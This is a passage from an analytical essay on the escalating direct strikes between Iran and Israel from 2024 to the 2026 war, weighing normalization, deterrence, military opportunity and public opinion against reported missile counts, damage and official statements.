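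The two-month delay counts against normalization. If the April attack had made direct attack easier to order, a killing in Tehran should have been enough to prompt another, since it was a graver affront than a killing in Damascus. Iran waited until it had lost much more. The Gaza talks gave it a separate reason to wait, so the delay doesn't refute normalization, but the threshold for ordering a second attack had not dropped very far.

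### The barrage of 1 October

Iran fired between 180 and 200 ballistic missiles in two waves and called the operation True Promise 2. It said its targets were three air bases (Nevatim, Tel Nof and Hatzerim) and the headquarters of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, at Glilot near Tel Aviv. It used no drones or cruise missiles.

The change of weapons gave the defenders less time to respond. An Iranian drone takes up to ten hours to reach Israel and a ballistic missile takes under fifteen minutes, according to Kasapoğlu's *The Israel-Iran War Enters a New Stage*. Iran also used more solid-fuelled missiles, which need less preparation before launch than the liquid-fuelled types that made up most of the April salvo. Iran said these included the Fattah-1, which can steer with a movable nozzle, but Kasapoğlu found no independent confirmation of its use.

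Iran also gave less diplomatic warning than in April, when it had told its neighbours about three days ahead. This time it reportedly alerted the United States a few hours before, though American officials said they had received no direct warning. Iran did not issue the standard notice to pilots, and several airliners flew dangerously close to the launch sites. Kasapoğlu cites a New York Times report that Pezeshkian learned of the attack only once it had begun.

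Iran's choice of targets suggests that it wanted its missiles to get through Israel's defences. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, October 1, 2024* (2024) noted that Iran fired a large share of them at a small, densely populated part of central Israel, where the defenders would presumably have had to intercept every one. It judged that Iran meant to overload the defences there and do significant damage.

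The barrage did little damage. Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, said within hours that the attack appeared "defeated and ineffective", while the IRGC claimed that 90% of its missiles had hit their targets. Commercial satellite images that became available over the next few days support neither statement. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies counted about 32 points of impact around Nevatim air base (Brumfiel, 2024). Jeffrey Lewis, who led the work, told American public radio that the count "complicates the picture a lot" (WRKF, 2024).

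In Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle's *IMINT* (2024), Decker Eveleth, an imagery analyst who worked on the same pictures, counted at least 33 probable craters at the base, compared with five in April. Cloud may have hidden more. The missiles hit a hangar for refuelling aircraft and two other buildings. Two landed on either side of a row of F-35 shelters, and one shelter may have taken a direct hit without collapsing. Most of the rest hit open ground or taxiways, which Israel quickly repaired. At Glilot he found only two impacts, the nearer about 520 metres from Mossad's building. Videos from Tel Nof showed secondary explosions, a sign that something there had burned. Israel said it had lost no aircraft.

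The 33 hits at Nevatim were 17 or 18% of all the missiles Iran fired, not counting hits elsewhere. In April, the five hits there were about 4% of the ballistic missiles. The share that got through at this one base had therefore risen at least fourfold, though Israel may have let some through on purpose. RANE thought on the first day that the defenders might have judged some of the missiles harmless. Eveleth doubted this because many of the misses at Nevatim landed only metres from something valuable, and he thought Israel probably couldn't predict where a manoeuvring missile would land to within five metres. But he accepted that Israel might have protected Glilot first because it is in a city, or saved interceptors for another day. If it did, part of the rise was due to Israel's choices rather than better Iranian missiles.

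Part of a falling missile killed a Palestinian labourer in Jericho, in the West Bank, the only person the barrage killed directly. An Israeli man died of a heart attack, and shrapnel lightly injured two people in Tel Aviv. The toll was low in large part because of shelters and because Iran targeted air bases, which are mostly empty land. One missile left a large crater at a school in the town of Gedera.

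### Larger by which measure

Most accounts describe the October attack as bigger than the one in April, and it was by the measures that matter most to the defender. But the two barrages were different kinds of attack, so the comparison depends on what one counts.

| Measure | 13–14 April | 1 October | October as a multiple of April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | About 120 | 180–200 | 1.5–1.7 |
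| All drones and missiles | About 320 | 180–200 | About 0.6 |
| Impacts at Nevatim | 5 | At least 33 | At least 6.6 |
| Warning | About three days to neighbours | Hours at most | Much shorter |
| Targets | Military sites, mostly in the south and the Golan | Three air bases and Mossad's headquarters near Tel Aviv | Closer to cities |
| Damage | Minor | Minor, but more of it | Above 1 |
| Direct deaths | None | One | No ratio possible |
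| Publicity | Order shown on state television | Commanders shown directing the attack | About the same |

The attack used half or two thirds more ballistic missiles than the previous one, but about two fifths fewer weapons overall. Both figures are correct, so whether Iran appears to have escalated depends on which measure one uses.

Within a day, the Pentagon's comparison of the October and April attacks no longer specified ballistic missiles. Its spokesman, Pat Ryder, first told reporters that Iran had fired about twice as many ballistic missiles as in April, according to the AFP report on SpaceWar. That was already somewhat high, since even 200 missiles are only about 1.7 times the 120 fired in April. *U.S. Assets in Mediterranean Again Helped Defend Israel Against Iranian Missiles*, Lopez's report for the military's news service, then said Ryder had called the attack nearly twice the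 "scope" of April's. USIP repeated the comparison as twice the size "in terms of scope". Anyone who saw only the later wording would assume that Iran had fired about twice as much of everything.

The multiple k in the simple rule for growing strikes compares a reply with the strike it answers, but the table compares Iran's second barrage with its first. True Promise 2 was larger than Iran's first barrage, but it took far fewer lives than the attacks it answered. It killed one bystander, and it came in response to three killings and, more loosely, to a fortnight that had wrecked Hezbollah's leadership. Iranian officials called it proportionate and said that they had no intention of escalating further.

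Bagheri, Iran's chief of staff, had promised in April that the next operation would be "much larger", but he never said by what measure. Iran could therefore declare the promise kept, which it could hardly have done if he had named a number of drones.

### Israel's strikes of 26 October

Netanyahu said the same night that Iran had made a big mistake and would pay for it. Israel retaliated 25 days later, compared with five days in April.

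Israel spent much of that time choosing targets. Senior Israeli officials wanted to hit Iran's nuclear sites, and oil installations were also under discussion. Biden said beforehand that the United States would not support an attack on the nuclear sites (Davenport 2024, *Under U.S. Pressure, Israel Avoids Iran Nuclear Targets*). By mid-October his administration had obtained an assurance that Israel would not strike either kind of target (Associated Press, published by ABC News, *Israel attacks Iran in series of pre-dawn airstrikes targeting military infrastructure*). In return, Washington sent Israel a THAAD battery, which shoots down ballistic missiles. Grajewski (2024), in *Iran Has Shown Its Vulnerabilities*, thinks this may have encouraged Israel to keep to military sites, while adding protection against whatever Iran did next.

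Israel warned Iran before this attack, which it had not done in April. Axios' *Israel sent message to Iran ahead of attack and warned against response* (2024) reports that Israel sent Tehran a message on Friday 25 October telling it not to respond. According to passages from the same report quoted in TASS's *Israel warned Iran of attack ahead of time*, Israel had told Iran through third countries, in general terms, what it would and would not hit. It had also threatened a heavier attack if Iran retaliated, especially if Israeli civilians were hurt. Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, confirmed part of this. In The New Arab's *Iran FM says 'received indications' before Israeli attack*, he says that Iran had had indications of an attack since the evening and had exchanged messages with parties he did not name.

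The strikes came before dawn on the 26th, in three waves against about 20 sites. Israel said more than 100 aircraft took part, flying some 2,000 kilometres. They first hit air defences in Syria and Iraq to clear a path, then struck the defences inside Iran with air-launched ballistic missiles, which are harder to intercept than ground-launched ones. The later waves hit military sites and missile factories. Grajewski lists four S-300 batteries (Iran's most advanced air-defence systems), a drone plant, and buildings at Parchin, Khojir and Shahroud where Iran made solid fuel for its missiles. The Israelis had singled out the industrial fuel mixers, which sanctions make very hard to replace. Some Israeli and American sources thought Iran would need a year to recover.

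Iran said that four soldiers had died, and later gave a total of at least five dead.

Israel kept its promise to spare nuclear and oil sites, but only narrowly. One of the buildings it hit at Parchin had housed research for Iran's past nuclear weapons programme, a strike Grajewski calls "symbolic". Israel also left an oil refinery standing but destroyed the air-defence battery that guarded it, along with air-defence positions beside a petrochemical complex and a gas field.

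Israel's October strike was larger in almost every respect than its strike on 19 April, when a few missiles disabled one radar near Isfahan and killed nobody. The October strike hit about 20 targets, including four batteries, did lasting damage to an industry, and killed people. It was also the first time Israel's military had openly attacked Iran, according to the ABC News report. Israel had said nothing about the April strike, which let Tehran pretend that nothing had happened, but the army announced the October operation while its aircraft were still in the air.

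That announcement may matter more for the threshold than the number of aircraft. Until 2024, the threshold seems to have been an openly acknowledged attack on the other country's territory. Only Iran crossed it in April, and Israel did so on 26 October. Warning is the one measure that did not escalate on both sides. Iran gave less warning than in April and Israel gave more, so the expectation that attackers warn less as direct attacks become normal holds only for Iran.

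Observers disagreed about how restrained the strike was. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Israel conducts airstrikes against Iranian military targets*, Sanam Vakil of Chatham House, a London research institute, interpreted the choice of military targets as a message that Israel wanted no further escalation for the moment. Grajewski thought that officials on both sides were calling the strike limited when it probably was not, because it had left Iran's nuclear and energy sites exposed to the next attack. Both can be right, since Israel limited what it destroyed that night but also made a larger attack easier, which came to matter in 2025.

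### Why both sides hit harder

Iran appears to have chosen its weapons in October to correct what had failed in April. Carter and Kagan had predicted in April that it would do this. The drones and cruise missiles used in the April attack had given Israel hours of notice, and hardly any had arrived. In October Iran dropped them, added missiles that were faster to launch and harder to intercept, gave less warning, and concentrated much of the salvo on a small area. PISM likewise interprets the change as an adaptation to an attack that had not worked. The change also fits the political scientist Russell Leng's finding that governments that fail in one crisis tend to become more coercive in the next.

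Iran chose a better chance of hitting its targets over a larger number of weapons. If it had wanted above all to look bigger, it might have kept the drones, which are cheap. Sending 170 of them along with 200 missiles would have given newspapers a record total to report. The choice isn't conclusive evidence that Iran cared more about effect than appearance, because videos of warheads coming down on an Israeli air base probably impressed its supporters more than drones that never got there.

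But learning cannot explain why Iran attacked at all. The obvious cause is the accumulated killings, which the IRGC cited. Aaron Pilkington, a US Air Force analyst, argues in Defense One's *Iran's Oct. 1 strike on Israel had several meanings* that Iran wanted more than revenge. In his account, it also wanted to slow Israel's advance in Lebanon, to save face in front of allied groups that had watched it leave Hamas to fight alone, and to restore a deterrent that had rested largely on Hezbollah. Saving face is close to pressure to exceed the previous strike, but Iran needed its allies to see it act as their protector, and there is little sign that they were comparing the salvo with the one in April.

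A different mixture of motives explains Israel's strike. On 1 October, RANE predicted a small strike because few Israelis had been hurt, which would leave the government with weak political grounds for a broad counterattack, as in April. PISM correctly expected a more far-reaching reply because the barrage was bigger and more effective. Low casualties did not limit Israel's reply a second time. This is the best evidence in the October round for some upward pressure, since Biden's argument in April that a successful defence was a victory in itself had lost much of its force. The Jerusalem Post commentary *Israel must respond to Iran's massive ballistic missile attack* shows the mood after the barrage. It compared "taking the win" to releasing a gunman because his victim wore a bullet-proof vest. Its main complaint was that people had grown too used to hundreds of missiles flying over Israel,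 and that Iran was trying to make such attacks "a new normal".

The columnist argues that if each attack shocks the world less, the victim has a reason to hit back hard enough to stop the attacks from becoming routine. Normalization and escalation are usually described as separate processes, but in this argument the first leads to the second. Nothing shows that the cabinet shared this reasoning, though. Netanyahu put his own rule more modestly: "Whoever attacks us – we attack them." That commits Israel to replying, but not to a reply of any particular size.

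Military opportunity explains Israel's choice of targets better than a wish to make a public show of force. A government choosing targets for show would have picked something more spectacular than fuel mixers, but destroying them matters a great deal to a military that expects to fight Iran again. Israel also had more opportunity than in April, when it put off its reply at the last minute for fear of what Hezbollah might do. By late October it had killed Hezbollah's leadership and invaded southern Lebanon, and the group could no longer threaten it in the same way. The two sides' strikes also grew unevenly, as expected if opportunity drove the growth. Israel's was larger than in April on nearly every measure, while Iran's was larger on some and smaller on others.

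Both governments also said they were responding to more than one attack. Iran cited the deaths of three men, and Israel's army cited months of continuous attacks by Iran and its allies. A strike that looks larger than the last may therefore only match the combined grievances behind it. Outsiders can't check this, because each side decides which grievances to count.

Pressure to outdo the other side's last strike therefore explains less of the escalation than the growing size of the strikes suggests. The killings and the collapse of Hezbollah account for Iran's decision to attack, and the failure of its April attack accounts for how it attacked. Israel chose most of its targets because it had the opportunity to hit them. But a wish to be seen hitting harder explains at least as well as anything else why Israel struck widely, and said so, after an attack that had done it little harm.

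### Whether Iran's strikes backfired

Iran launched both barrages to deter Israel, but two days after Israel's strikes Grajewski judged that they had "largely backfired". The April attack was supposed to stop Israel from killing Iranians and their allies, yet within six months Israel had killed Haniyeh, Nasrallah and Nilforoushan. The October attack was meant to restore Iran's deterrent but weakened it, by bringing on a strike that stripped Iran of air defences and of much of its capacity to make missiles. Grajewski also thought the attacks had shown that Iran's arsenal was limited and of questionable reliability, and had left Israel more confident about striking Iran again. She had warned on 3 October that the exchange could become a futile cycle in which each Iranian salvo exposed Iran's weakness without altering the balance.

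In Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle, Eveleth concluded instead that Iran had shown it could hurt Israel if it chose to, and the craters at Nevatim support him. An air base is a hard target with few people in the open, but the same missiles would have killed many in a crowded army camp or a residential district. He also argued that in a long war Iran could keep firing until Israel ran out of interceptors, because interceptors cost more than ballistic missiles and Iran was expanding all three of its missile production sites. Kasapoğlu, a critic of Tehran, agreed that the salvo had proved Iran's missiles could penetrate Israeli airspace, and observed that a nuclear attack would be catastrophic at that rate of interception.

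Those who think Iran's strikes restored some deterrence can also point to Israel's behaviour. Israel left the nuclear and oil sites alone, waited for an American missile-defence battery before it acted, and asked Iran in advance not to reply. If Israel had not feared another barrage, it would not have needed to wait for the battery or make the request.

This is a reasonable case for Israeli caution, but American pressure, for which there is good evidence, would have produced the same restraint over targets. Eveleth did not claim that Israel would be deterred; he said that depended on Israeli politics and personalities. His argument about factories also weakened somewhat three weeks later, when Israel bombed the fuel plants on which the expansion relied. Iran had shown that it could get missiles through, and Israel responded by attacking the means of making them, as one would expect from a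 government that took the threat seriously but was not deterred by it.

Grajewski is more convincing on whether Iran achieved what it said it wanted, since Israel was bombing Hezbollah again on 2 October, the day after the barrage. Her stronger claim, that the strikes left Iran worse off than restraint would have, is harder to establish. Israel had grown more confident all summer while Iran held its fire, and it might well have found another occasion to attack Iran's air defences. Grajewski herself notes that many in Tehran concluded from the Haniyeh affair that doing nothing could also harm Iran.

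### What the two publics wanted

Many Israelis thought the October strike was too weak. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Israeli Voice Index* (2024), which surveyed 750 Israelis between 28 October and 3 November, 43.5% held this view, 40.9% thought the strike was appropriately strong, and only 3.5% thought it was too strong. The gap between the two largest groups is smaller than the margin of error. Among Jewish respondents, 51% on the right called the strike too weak, compared with 32% in the centre and 28% on the left, according to the Institute's *Deep Divisions Between Israelis on a Diplomatic Agreement with Hezbollah* (2024). Among voters for Netanyahu's party, Likud, the figure was 50.5%.

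In April a narrow majority of the Jewish Israelis whom Nir and colleagues polled had preferred not to reply at all. The two polls can't be properly compared, because the April question mentioned a downside of replying and the October one did not. Still, in October more than four Israelis in ten thought a strike on about 20 sites was too small, even though the previous one had hit a single radar. They may have had in mind the whole year of war, or the nuclear sites that Israel had not struck, but apparently not the last Israeli strike or an Iranian barrage that had directly killed no Israeli. About half of the prime minister's own voters also wanted a larger strike and he did not order one, so if public pressure pushes leaders to exceed the last blow, its effect here was weak.

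The Iranian survey evidence was collected between the two strikes. The University of Maryland researchers cited in the April discussion described the October result as slightly more cautious about retaliation than the March one. The full tables in CISSM's *October 2024 National Probability Sample Survey* (2025) show that the share who wanted Iran to punish every violation of its waters or airspace fell only from 74.1 to 71.5%, which is within the margin of error. The share who would rather avoid a bigger conflict also fell, from 21.6 to 19.5%, while the share who answered that it depends rose from 0.6 to 6.6%. In August 2019, 76.6% had wanted punishment in response to a similar question. Iranian support for retaliation in principle was thus high before the two countries began exchanging strikes and stayed at about the same level afterwards. The question did not cover how large a reply should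 be, so the results cannot show whether Iranians wanted each strike to be larger than the last.

A separate poll helps explain why the fall of Hezbollah mattered so much in Tehran. The Middle East Institute reports that 66% of the 1,189 Iranians questioned between 21 September and 3 October thought supporting allied groups abroad made them safer at home. Israel was destroying the most important of those groups while the poll was under way.

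### The reply that Iran threatened

Before Israel struck on 26 October, Iranian leaders had publicly committed to striking back harder if it retaliated. Pezeshkian had promised a "more crushing response", and the IRGC had threatened "crushing and destructive attacks".

Iran at first played down the attack, as it had in April. State television reported limited damage, mocked the claim that 100 aircraft had hit 20 targets, and showed children going to school. But this time Israel had announced the attack and Iran had announced its dead, so Iran could not dismiss it as an attack by toy drones, as it had in April. Tasnim, a news agency close to the IRGC, promised a proportionate response. Two days later, according to GZERO Media's *Iran keeps cards close to its chest after Israeli attack*, the foreign ministry spoke of using all available tools for a "definite" reply. In early November Khamenei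 threatened Israel and the United States with a crushing response.

Washington answered with a warning of its own. In The Times of Israel's *US warned Iran it won't be able to restrain Israel*, an American official describes telling the Iranians that if they attacked again, the United States could not hold Israel back or ensure that its next strike would be as carefully limited. American pressure had restrained Israel in mid-October, and Washington now used the prospect of an unrestrained Israeli strike to deter Iran.

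Iran did not strike again in 2024. At the end of October, Grajewski listed mostly practical reasons for holding back. Iran had lost air defences that it would need when Israel replied, and it could not quickly replace the missiles it fired. A new attack might ruin the chance of ceasefires in Lebanon and Gaza that would give Hezbollah time to recover. The American election was days away, and if Donald Trump won, as he did, he might encourage Israel to attack Iran's nuclear sites. But Grajewski also thought that holding back could make Iran look weak and invite further Israeli operations.

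Under the simple rule, Israel's reply of 26 October had a multiple well above 1 by targets, damage and deaths. Iran did not strike back, so its multiple was zero. Iran had also not retaliated in April, but that Israeli strike was small enough for Iran to deny. The October strike was large, public and deadly, and Iran had promised beforehand to exceed it. If any strike could force a government to hit back harder, this one should have. Iran's restraint therefore contradicts the rule that each side is forced to exceed the last strike, but it is consistent with a weaker version in which governments feel pressure to escalate, say so loudly, and give in to it when they think they can handle the consequences.

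Kahn's point that fear grows with the size of the last strike fits here, but Israel's strike also left Iran weaker. A reply that destroys the other side's defences can end an exchange in a way that a symbolic one cannot. However, if the loser then stays silent, we can conclude only that it is unable to respond for the moment.

It is also unclear how long Iran must go without replying before we can conclude that it has decided not to. Iran took 62 days to answer the killing of Haniyeh, and for most of that time analysts wondered whether it ever would. By the end of 2024, 66 days had passed since Israel's strikes. Iran's officials still said that they would respond, and given the delay that summer, outsiders could not be sure whether Iran had dropped the threat or only postponed it.

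## The wars of June 2025 and February 2026

Iran never carried out the separate reply it had promised after Israel's strikes of 26 October 2024. Israel also launched the next direct attack, on 13 June 2025. It had already answered Iran's barrage of 1 October 2024, and Iran had not fired on Israel from its own soil since. The war of February 2026 began in much the same way, with an American and Israeli attack eight months after Iran had last fired.

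Neither war began as a reply to an Iranian strike, but the exchanges of 2024 could still have helped cause them. They might have made a large attack on Iran thinkable, left Iran less able to defend itself, or led leaders to believe they could survive any Iranian retaliation.

### June 2025: an attack with no new strike to answer

Israeli aircraft began bombing Iran at about 3:15 a.m. local time, according to the briefing in the United Nations' *Meeting in Wake of Israeli Air Strikes on Iran*. The events just before the attack were diplomatic. On 12 June the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations for the first time since 2005. The White House's two-month deadline for a nuclear deal expired the same day, although talks were still under way.

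In *Operation Rising Lion*, the speech announcing the attack, Netanyahu (2025) gave Iran's nuclear programme as the reason. He said that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs, had started to turn it into weapons, and might have one within a year. He mentioned the 2024 barrages twice, first to show what Iran's missiles could do and then in a list of Israeli successes. After Iran's two attacks that year, he said, "we struck back inside Iran itself". Since he told the public that Israel had already retaliated, he was probably not trying to present the new attack as retaliation.

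Israel's diplomats used language somewhat closer to retaliation. Danon and Sa’ar (2025), in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, told the Security Council that the operation came in response to "the threat of imminent Iranian attacks". They also cited both barrages of 2024 and described an "ongoing armed conflict", but a response to a threatened attack is a pre-emptive strike. Meron, in *Statement by Ambassador Daniel Meron*, made the same case in Geneva and said that Iran had fired more than 400 ballistic missiles in 2024. Netanyahu's figure of 300 is much closer to the usual counts for the two barrages, which total 300 to 320.

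### Twelve days of war

Israel bombed nuclear sites, missile bases and air defences, and killed much of Iran's military leadership and at least ten nuclear scientists. Iran fired back at Israeli cities as well as military sites. On 22 June the United States, which in 2024 had only helped to shoot down Iran's missiles, bombed the nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025), the United States said it had acted in collective self-defence on Israel's behalf and had aimed only at the nuclear programme.

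Iran retaliated the next day, after warning Washington, by firing 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. Nobody was hurt. Trump thanked Iran for the notice and called the attack "a very weak response".

A ceasefire took effect on 24 June. It nearly failed within hours, because Israel accused Iran of firing after the deadline and sent aircraft to retaliate. Trump pressed Netanyahu to call them back, and Israel settled for destroying one radar near Tehran, much as it had near Isfahan in April 2024.

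| | October 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | One night for each side | 12 days |
| Iranian ballistic missiles | 180–200 | Over 550 |
| Iranian drones | None | Over 1,000 |
| Direct deaths from Iran's fire | 1, in the West Bank | 33, by Israel's count |
| Israel's main targets | Air defences, missile factories | Nuclear sites, missile forces, commanders, scientists |
| Deaths in Iran | At least 5 | 1,060 (government) to 1,190 (a US-based rights group) |

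Iran fired about three times as many ballistic missiles as it had in October, but over twelve days rather than one night. It averaged about 46 a day, a quarter of the October total, and its salvos shrank during the war as Israel destroyed launchers. Deaths increased much more clearly, but very unevenly, with at least 32 people dying in Iran for each person who died in Israel. Even if Iran felt pressure to exceed the strike it was answering, its response fell far short of that strike.

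### February 2026: the attack on Iran's leadership

The lead-up to the second war was longer and more visible. *All the President's men*, a New York Times reconstruction by Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues, traces it to December 2025, when Netanyahu asked Trump to approve an Israeli attack on Iran's missile sites. In January Iranian forces violently suppressed mass protests, and Trump threatened to intervene. The United States had no aircraft carriers in the region at that point, and on 14 January Netanyahu asked Trump to wait until Israel had more interceptors. By mid-February the United States had assembled a force that could fight for several weeks. Talks about Iran's nuclear programme continued until 26 February and broke down over whether Iran could enrich any uranium.

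American and Israeli forces timed their attack for the morning of Saturday 28 February because the CIA had learned that Ali Khamenei would be at his compound in Tehran then, while other leaders met there. The daylight attack killed him. Israel said that about 200 of its fighter jets took part, roughly twice as many aircraft as in October 2024. A missile also hit a girls' school in the southern town of Minab, and Iranian media reported 180 dead.

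Neither attacker described this as a reply to a recent strike. Trump spoke of "eliminating imminent threats" and of 47 years of Iranian hostility (CTV News, *Read US President Trump’s statement on Iran in full*). He also complained that Iran had refused every chance to give up its nuclear ambitions (AP, *Trump says the U.S. has begun ‘major combat operations in Iran’*, 2026). Netanyahu spoke of removing an existential threat (Israel National News). *Trump says US carrying out major combat operations* (Ward, 2026) reports that the two governments had repeatedly warned they would strike again if Iran pressed on with its nuclear and missile programmes. They were therefore punishing Iran for what it was building, and Iran could not have avoided this simply by refraining from attacks.

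Iran began launching missiles about two and a half hours after the first bombs fell, whereas in 2024 it had taken days to respond. Israel estimated that Iran had launched about 170 ballistic missiles that day, slightly fewer than on 1 October 2024, but it aimed at many more places. The IRGC said it had targeted American bases in Qatar, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Missiles and drones also came down on or near Riyadh, Kuwait's airport and residential parts of Dubai, where a hotel caught fire. On 1 March a missile killed nine people in the Israeli town of Beit Shemesh, and drones forced a Saudi oil refinery to close. Attacks on tankers left about 150 freight ships waiting outside the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Gulf.

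A ceasefire followed on 8 April, according to Devdiscourse's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), although it did not end the strikes for good.

### The thresholds that were new

By June 2025, Israel and Iran had each already fired openly at the other's territory. Several other limits had survived 2024, and Israel crossed most of them on the first night. It bombed the nuclear sites it had spared in October 2024, and Netanyahu took credit for killing Iranian scientists, which Israel had never before acknowledged doing. The most important limit was probably that each direct attack in 2024 had been a single operation that ended by morning, after which the country attacked could decide whether to continue. Netanyahu now announced a campaign that would last "as many days as it takes", which removed the pause in which Iran had twice decided not to respond.

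American entry was also new, as was the bombardment of cities by both sides. In 2024 Iran had said it was aiming at air bases and intelligence headquarters.

In February 2026 the attackers killed a head of state and called on Iranians to overthrow what was left of his government. Netanyahu had told Iranians in June 2025 that their liberation was near, but he presented this as a hope alongside the military aims. Iran fired on Arab countries that had taken no part in the attack, hitting airports and hotels there as well as American bases. This was a new kind of target, so counting missiles misses most of the change.

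The size of the 2026 attack had little to do with outdoing anyone. Trump at first leaned towards a small strike, with a bigger one to follow if Iran still would not give up enrichment. Vice-President JD Vance, who opposed the war, argued that if the United States was going to attack, it should "go big and go fast". The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, reports his reasoning that overwhelming force might achieve the objectives quickly. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told congressional leaders that Israel was determined to act and that Iran would then hit American bases regardless of who had struck first, so the United States should join in from the start. His argument shows how expecting retaliation can enlarge the first strike, although some Democrats found it circular, since the American build-up was part of what might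 draw Iranian fire.

### One long war or several

After each war began, the attackers' lawyers argued that their side had not started a new conflict. The American letter of June 2025 called Israel's attack the "latest stage" of an international armed conflict and cited the barrages of 2024. The United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) used the same phrase for the February attack and referred to the June letter. In April the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, described the new war as "only the latest round" in a statement reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library as *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). In a passage quoted by the Open Legal Blog Archive (2026), he dated the conflict to June 2025 "at the very least" and reasoned that it had not ended before the February attack.

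Taken at face value, these statements support the idea that each war was the next step in a sequence, but governments have a legal reason to say so. If the old war never ended, they can claim self-defence without pointing to a new Iranian attack. The US legal adviser's statement appeared days before a deadline for the administration to obtain approval for the war (Lewis and Zengerle, 2026, *US legal adviser says Iran war justified by Tehran’s ‘aggression’ over decades*). A legal analysis in Just Security called the continuing conflict a "red herring", because Washington had still not shown that Iran had carried out an armed attack. Iran's ambassador rejected the self-defence argument altogether (L’Orient Today, *At the UN Tehran condemns strikes on Iran*).

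Even if Rubinstein is right about the law, two battles can belong to the same war without one causing the other. The letters suggest a modest form of normalization, in which each attack becomes a precedent that lawyers can cite for the next. However, the letters were all written after the attacks they defend, so they are poor evidence of why anyone ordered those attacks.

### Iran's weakened defences and Hezbollah's collapse

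The best-supported link between 2024 and the June war is military opportunity. *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year*, a Washington Post investigation by Shih, Strobel and Mekhennet based on current and former officials, reports that Netanyahu gave a general order to prepare after Israel had wrecked Iran's air defences and crippled Hezbollah. By March 2025 senior Israeli officials had decided to attack by June, with or without the United States. One person with knowledge of the matter said they chose that deadline because Iran would have rebuilt its air defences by the second half of the year.

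This connection is causal, and it starts with Iran's own barrage, which provoked the strikes that did the damage. The October strikes also left Israel with an unsolved problem, Iran's missile production. The Jerusalem Post reports that Israeli officials had expected production to take years to recover. But it recovered quickly, and intelligence suggested that output could double by the end of 2025.

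But the opportunity also came from Lebanon, which Netanyahu emphasised. In Ynetnews' *Netanyahu*, he says he ordered the elimination of Iran's nuclear programme in November 2024, shortly after the killing of Nasrallah. He argued that Iran would rush for a bomb once it had lost the allies who protected it. Hezbollah's defeat thus made an attack safer and, in his view, more urgent. The New York Times, as summarised in The Jerusalem Post, reported that support for a strike grew within the Israeli cabinet after Iran's "string of setbacks", a phrase that does not separate Lebanon from the lost air defences either.

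It is unclear whether Israel would have attacked if Iran's defences had been intact. The risk would have been higher, but Israel reported destroying more than 120 anti-aircraft missile launchers during the June war, so it could evidently destroy air defences as part of a larger campaign. If Hezbollah had not collapsed, Israel would also have had to expect a heavy rocket attack from Lebanon, the fear that had delayed its reply in April 2024. Hezbollah's defeat therefore seems at least as important as the October damage, and Israel would probably have pursued it whether or not Iran had fired any missiles.

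Accounts that focus on the nuclear programme give the events of 2024 a smaller role. Monash Lens' *Israel's attack on Iran* (2025) describes a "point of no return", reached when Israeli intelligence found that Iran had obtained trigger components and was running successful weapons experiments. Israel Hayom's *This was the moment Israel decided to strike Iran without US support* (2025) cites a senior Israeli official as saying that Netanyahu ordered preparations after Israel detected nuclear activity following Nasrallah's death. American intelligence agencies also saw the research but never concluded that Khamenei had decided to build a bomb. Shih and colleagues report that Israeli officials privately agreed he had not.

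Shih and colleagues conclude that Israel was seizing an opportunity rather than reacting to new intelligence. An Israeli official they interviewed agreed that there had been "no better time", but said Israel had acted out of necessity because it might not notice if Iran rushed to build a weapon. The two explanations are compatible. Israel had wanted for decades to stop Iran from getting a bomb, which explains why it wanted to attack, and the events of 2024 help to explain why it did so in 2025.

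The IAEA's finding of 12 June came the day before the attack and was useful for Israel's diplomats to cite, but it did not cause the attack. Netanyahu had first planned to strike in late April.

### Whether direct attack had become thinkable

Some evidence suggests that the exchanges changed what Israeli leaders would consider. The EurAsian Times reports that their discussions about bombing nuclear sites became more urgent after the barrage of 1 October. Three days after the June ceasefire, Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, said that Iran no longer had immunity and that the truce would last only as long as Iran did not rebuild its missile and nuclear programmes. This comes close to making direct attack routine policy. But Katz dated the end of Iran's immunity to the Hamas attack of October 2023, before either state had openly struck the other.

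Israel had also been thinking about this attack for a long time. By the middle of 2023, its intelligence service and air force had picked out hundreds of possible targets in Iran, according to the Jerusalem Post. In late 2024, planners had to turn the list into an operation. None of the officials Shih and colleagues quote says the 2024 strikes made the larger attack easier to order. That isn't conclusive, since people rarely say they have got used to something, but it means the evidence for the claim is mostly the order of events.

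The other signs of normalization are mixed. The gaps between exchanges grew longer, from 165 days before October 2024 to 230 before the June war and 249 before the February one. Israel sent Tehran messages before its October strikes and gave no warning in June, but a plan to kill commanders in their homes required surprise. The provocation did become smaller, in that Iran had launched no new strike. But a government pursuing an old aim would also attack without a new strike to answer, so this fits both normalization and the nuclear explanation.

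Oil prices returned to roughly their earlier level within two days of the ceasefire in the June war, which might have encouraged the belief that another attack would do little economic damage. But the 2026 war caused what the Irish Times calls the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market.

The June 2025 attack was in one respect an obstacle to a second one, because the White House had spent eight months insisting that it had obliterated Iran's nuclear facilities. At the final meeting on 26 February 2026, the communications director, Steven Cheung, asked how the administration would explain a new war after making that claim, but Trump went ahead.

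### The belief that Iran's reply would be survivable

The low death toll from Iran's 2024 barrages very likely figured in Israel's planning for June 2025, but it does not seem to have reassured the military planners much. They wanted to cripple Iran before it could hit back, and around January 2025 they feared they would have to tell the government that they could not do it quickly. They did not have a workable plan until April. Netanyahu publicly used the 2024 barrages to argue that Iran's missiles were an intolerable danger. The claim that leaders had learned not to fear Iran's retaliation remains an inference for this war.

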